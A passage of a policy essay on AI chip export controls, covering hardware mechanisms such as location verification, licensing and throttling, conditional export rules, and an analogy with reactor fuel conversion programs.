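The restriction has to be in the chip, because the buyer controls the building. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes chips that each hold a secret cryptographic key, and hardware features that could limit how many chips communicate in a cluster. A chip could presumably refuse to exchange data with any chip outside its permitted set. An older alternative was to restrict exports of switches and other network equipment, but McLoughlin and Fergusson report the objection that such equipment was cheap and easy to get from other countries.

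Other proposals deal with what happens after delivery. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that report their location and chips that stop working without a valid licence. In a simple location check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply, which can't travel faster than light. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The early versions would only reveal tampering, so inspectors would have to check the chips from time to time, and Beijing would have to let them in.

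rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, shows how governments could reward such features. An American exemption let a company in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 H100s' worth of chips a year without a licence. Burga would cut this to 200 in places where smuggling is likely, but keep the higher allowance for chips with certified security features. Burga's draft rule would accept location checks after 60 days, because advanced chips can already support them, and features that throttle performance after ten months. Many other features still need years of research, and Burga warns that requiring them too early could reduce performance or add prohibitive costs.

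Burga does not think capability-limited chips would be safe to sell to China or Russia, because a determined state could probably defeat the protections. This is a serious problem for applying the reactor model to China. Low-enriched uranium stays below 20 percent uranium-235 unless someone runs it through an enrichment plant, but an engineer who breaks the lock on a chip's link gets back all of the chip's capability.

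Buyers may refuse the features anyway. GAO's experts predicted in 2000 that remote monitoring would put off legitimate foreign customers and wouldn't reveal what a computer was being used for. Beijing's reaction to talk of location tracking in the H20 suggests they were right about the customers. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the proposed act, which would require location checks, explicitly forbids all three. But according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the act has a second stage in which the government could require anti-tampering features or throttling within two years. A foreign buyer might reasonably see little difference between throttling and a kill switch.

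Conversion also put obligations on both reactor owners and the United States. Under the Schumer Amendment, a reactor owner received HEU only after promising to switch to LEU, and only while the United States was working on a suitable fuel. A similar rule for chips would license H200s to buyers who promised to move to training-limited chips, and would require the United States to develop those chips. The January 2026 rule has neither condition.

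A chip program would also need a counterpart to the fuel return program, with buyers handing over their stronger chips in exchange for limited ones. Reactor operators were often glad to give up their spent fuel because they had nowhere to put it. A Chinese company with smuggled Blackwells would want to keep using them, so the United States would have to offer a great deal in return. It would also have no good way of knowing how many the company had kept.
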